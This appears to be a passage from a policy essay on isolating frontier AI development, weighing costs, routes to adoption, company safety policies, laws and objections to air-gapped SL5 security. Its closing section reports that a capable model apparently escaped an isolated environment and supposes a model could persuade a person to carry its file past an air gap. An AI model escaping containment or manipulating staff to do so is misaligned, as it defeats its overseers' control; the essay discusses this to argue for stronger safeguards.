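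The third phase would answer the most important open question fairly cheaply. If a company spent 1% of a $10 billion computing budget on the isolated project and another 1% on identical work on a connected cluster, the comparison would cost $200 million. That is a lot for an experiment, but less than half the yearly cost of a 5% slowdown. The company should publish the result, because a small slowdown would weaken its rivals' main excuse for not isolating their own work.

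### Six routes to wider adoption

Some companies will not take these steps unless their rivals do too, for the competitive reasons described above. The table compares several ways governments and industry groups could change that. Its entries are judgements.

| Route | Who pays | Who decides | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company | Its executives and board | The company weakens the promise when it becomes expensive |
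| A shared standard | Each company that adopts it | The experts and companies that write it | Companies praise it and don't adopt it, or water it down |
| Procurement conditions | Government buyers, through higher prices | The buying agency | The company isolates only the copy it sells to the government |
| Regulation | Companies and their customers | Lawmakers and a regulator | The rules reward paperwork, or fix a design that soon becomes outdated |
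| Cheaper power or faster permits | The public, partly through less scrutiny of projects | Energy and planning authorities | The company takes the benefit, and nobody checks security after the site opens |
| Government-owned facilities | Taxpayers, with some money from companies | The government and the operating company | Delays, disputes over computing time, and one very attractive target |

### What the companies have promised

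Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The company itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security and keep comprehensive logs of its development work. It doesn't promise SL4 and says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

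The recommended level, SL4, also looks too low for its stated purpose. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not help even teams backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe. But a model that automates AI research would surely be a top priority for those states, and SL4 protects only against their standard operations. The policy still allows a higher level, since it ties security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime.

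In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic makes further promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can already make that case, Anthropic will match their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

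This last promise could help isolation spread. If a competitor showed that it could work in isolation without giving up too much, Anthropic would have to try to match it or explain why it couldn't. But the promise applies only if there is strong evidence of what the competitor has done, and companies tend to keep their security arrangements secret. An outside audit against a shared standard would make the promise easier to invoke.

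Companies can also change their policies. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders as well as insiders compromised by a state. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objects more broadly to the 2026 rewrite because Anthropic both promises to make a good argument for safety and decides what counts as one. Outside reviewers now have some role, but the company still makes the final decision.

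OpenAI's most relevant promise is in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. This is a good basis for isolating internal models, and the company's restrictions on Astra show that the rule can affect real work. However, the safeguards OpenAI described in August mainly limit what the models can reach, and the rule does not by itself commit the company to stopping a state from stealing the weights.

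In 2025, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggested that OpenAI adopt a goal of having at least the option of SL5, with a plan for reaching it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, approval by several people, staff screening, sandboxes with restricted outgoing traffic, and outside audits. It contains no such SL5 goal and does not mention an air gap or any RAND level.

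Google DeepMind has tied its plans more directly to RAND's scale. In 2025, Nevo criticised the company for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass casualty event. The criticism is fair, but it leaves out the higher levels in the same framework, which recommends about SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that fully automate it. The framework also says that the company's adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

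Most developers agree that model weights need protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found weight protections in 11 of the company policies it compared in 2025. But none of the three company policies described here promises SL5, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind make some of their protections depend on what others do. Voluntary promises alone are therefore unlikely to make isolation normal.

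### A standard that buyers and regulators could use

The draft SL5 standard could help with this by giving buyers and regulators a definition of what to ask for. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what SL5 adds or changes. Later revisions will map SL5 to the requirements for systems that handle secret US defence information, which should make it easier for government buyers to use.

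The draft isn't ready to become a legal requirement because its bandwidth limits and vetting rules are still unsettled. Mandating it too early could make companies spend heavily on shielding that turns out to be unnecessary. For now, the draft is more useful as a list of things to test in pilots and raise with chip vendors.

OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Isolation test results would fit naturally in this documentation, so that a developer could see before each run whether its air gap or egress limits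 had failed since the last one.

Government buyers have started to ask for more security. The US defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering, and to apply it to contractors. Its effect on isolation depends mainly on whether the requirements cover the environment where a company develops a model or only the copy the department receives.

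### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, each company sets a security goal that names the kinds of attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It then adopts measures to meet that goal, but the code does not require an air gap.

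These laws mostly depend on what companies choose to write in their own frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that new legislation increasingly uses them to hold companies to account. A regulator can punish a company for breaking its commitments, but that achieves little if the company committed only to ordinary commercial security.

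They may also miss the models that would benefit most from isolation. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to comply with both the California law and the EU code. The framework's risk assessments and mitigations apply to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones. If OpenAI used a model only internally, to automate research for a year, that model might get much less attention under this framework than a chatbot.

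Anthropic (2026) proposed a stronger law in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to maintain a security programme that covers their whole development environment and is designed to resist both insiders and outsiders. They would also have to run regular penetration tests, tell a government agency what kinds of problems they found, and report any theft of weights within 15 days.

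The proposal would cover internal development, which is a clear improvement. But it requires security "scaled to the consequences of compromise" without defining a level, so a company and a regulator could argue for years about what that means. A law could instead require developers above a certain capability to show that they could switch to SL5 within six months, without having to work that way yet. This would put similar costs on all the leading companies, and the regulator could check their readiness with rehearsals.

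The requirement would have to come after the pilots, since nobody has yet shown that the six-month switch works. It would also bind only companies within the law's jurisdiction. A US mandate would not slow a Chinese developer, so American companies would probably lobby against anything that slowed their research by more than a few percent.

### Power, permits and public sites

Governments can also offer developers faster electricity connections and planning approval in return for building securely, since delays to either can hold up a new model. On the earlier assumption that a month's delay costs $1 billion, a permit that brought a site into use two months sooner would be worth $2 billion, more than the $1.5 billion premium for building it securely. This works only if the release is waiting on the site, but it could cost the government little.

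In January 2025, President Biden issued an order that offered federal land for AI data centres and attached security conditions. President Trump revoked it in July 2025 and ordered faster permits for data centres without tying them to the security of AI models. In the UK, the AI Growth Zones announced in January 2025 offer data centres faster planning approval and help with power. A government could add SL5 construction rules to schemes like these for sites that will hold frontier weights, but it would have to do so before construction starts.

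The most ambitious route is for the government to own the site. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then the pilots, then full-scale facilities that companies help to run, much as contractors run the US Energy Department's national laboratories. Companies would get access to government counterintelligence, and taxpayers would share the cost of protecting people outside the companies. But several agencies would have to cooperate on a very large project, which could easily take longer than the pace of model development allows.

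US policy has moved partway towards this. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres that would serve military and intelligence users. The plan, NIST's draft guidance and the June 2026 presidential memorandum could together support a pilot, but none of them requires the government to build a site for frontier development.

A sensible policy would begin with one publicly funded pilot and use its results to set the standard. Procurement and permit conditions could follow, since they can start with a few sites. A legal duty to be ready should come last, once companies know what readiness costs. If AI automates research by 2027, though, there won't be time for this sequence, and governments would have to choose between imposing untested rules and relying on the companies' judgement.

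### Objections to isolation as a norm

**Isolation could concentrate power.** A company might keep its most capable model on a closed network that only a few hundred vetted people can use. Those people, or a government that controls their vetting, could then use the model for their own ends, and outsiders would be less likely to find out. The cost of SL5 could also keep smaller developers out of frontier work.

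The technical controls can partly address the first problem. Two-person approval and tamper-evident logs can restrict executives as well as spies, and Anthropic's industry recommendations call for limits on every employee, including the chief executive. A company could also give an outside body a copy of the logs and a say in who may change the rules, but this protects the public only if that body is independent and understands the logs. An air gap by itself makes abuse easier to hide, so any law that requires isolation should also require outside oversight. The burden on smaller developers is easier to limit, because SL5 needs to apply only to models above a high capability threshold.

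**Isolation could exclude outside evaluators.** Many evaluators test models over the internet from their own offices, which they could not do with a model on an SL5 Network. If the company vets its own visitors, it could also use security as an excuse to reject its critics.

Evaluators can work inside the isolated environment instead of testing remotely. They could use terminals in a Red Zone, query the model through the same interface as the staff, and run tests on confined machines. Anthropic's proposed law would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports. The evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would generally be free to publish their criticisms. A government or another independent body should vet them, and the company should review their findings only for secrets. Working inside would still be slower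 and more expensive than remote testing, and probably impossible for a volunteer or a small university team. The company could let such groups test weaker models outside the environment.

**Isolation protects little if the same weights serve customers.** This is the most serious practical objection, because a state can wait for the release and steal the weights then. Isolation still helps somewhat, because the delay reduces how much time the theft saves the state. Suppose a rival state is six months behind and the company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it. Stealing the model on the first day would gain the state six months, but if isolation holds until the release, the theft would gain it only two.

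A stronger reply is to isolate only internal models. The company would keep the weights of its most capable models on the isolated network and sell access to a smaller or weaker model with different weights. It would still have to decide which models are safe to expose. OpenAI set some precedent for this when it wrote, in its 2025 security principles for partnerships abroad, that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments". The same reasoning could apply to the service a company sells to its own customers.

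Isolating only internal models is the most realistic way to start, because it doesn't require millions of customers to reach an air-gapped machine. It also limits the slowdown to the work that most needs protection. But the company gives up revenue from its best model. The gap between what its staff and everyone else can use also widens, which makes the concern about concentrated power more serious. Some information would still leak, because a customer model trained on the internal model's outputs picks up some of its abilities.

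**Isolation may not contain the models themselves.** According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's July incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. An air gap would have been stricter, but a model behind one could still persuade someone to carry a file out. Companies that adopt isolation should therefore not use it as a reason to do less monitoring or alignment work.
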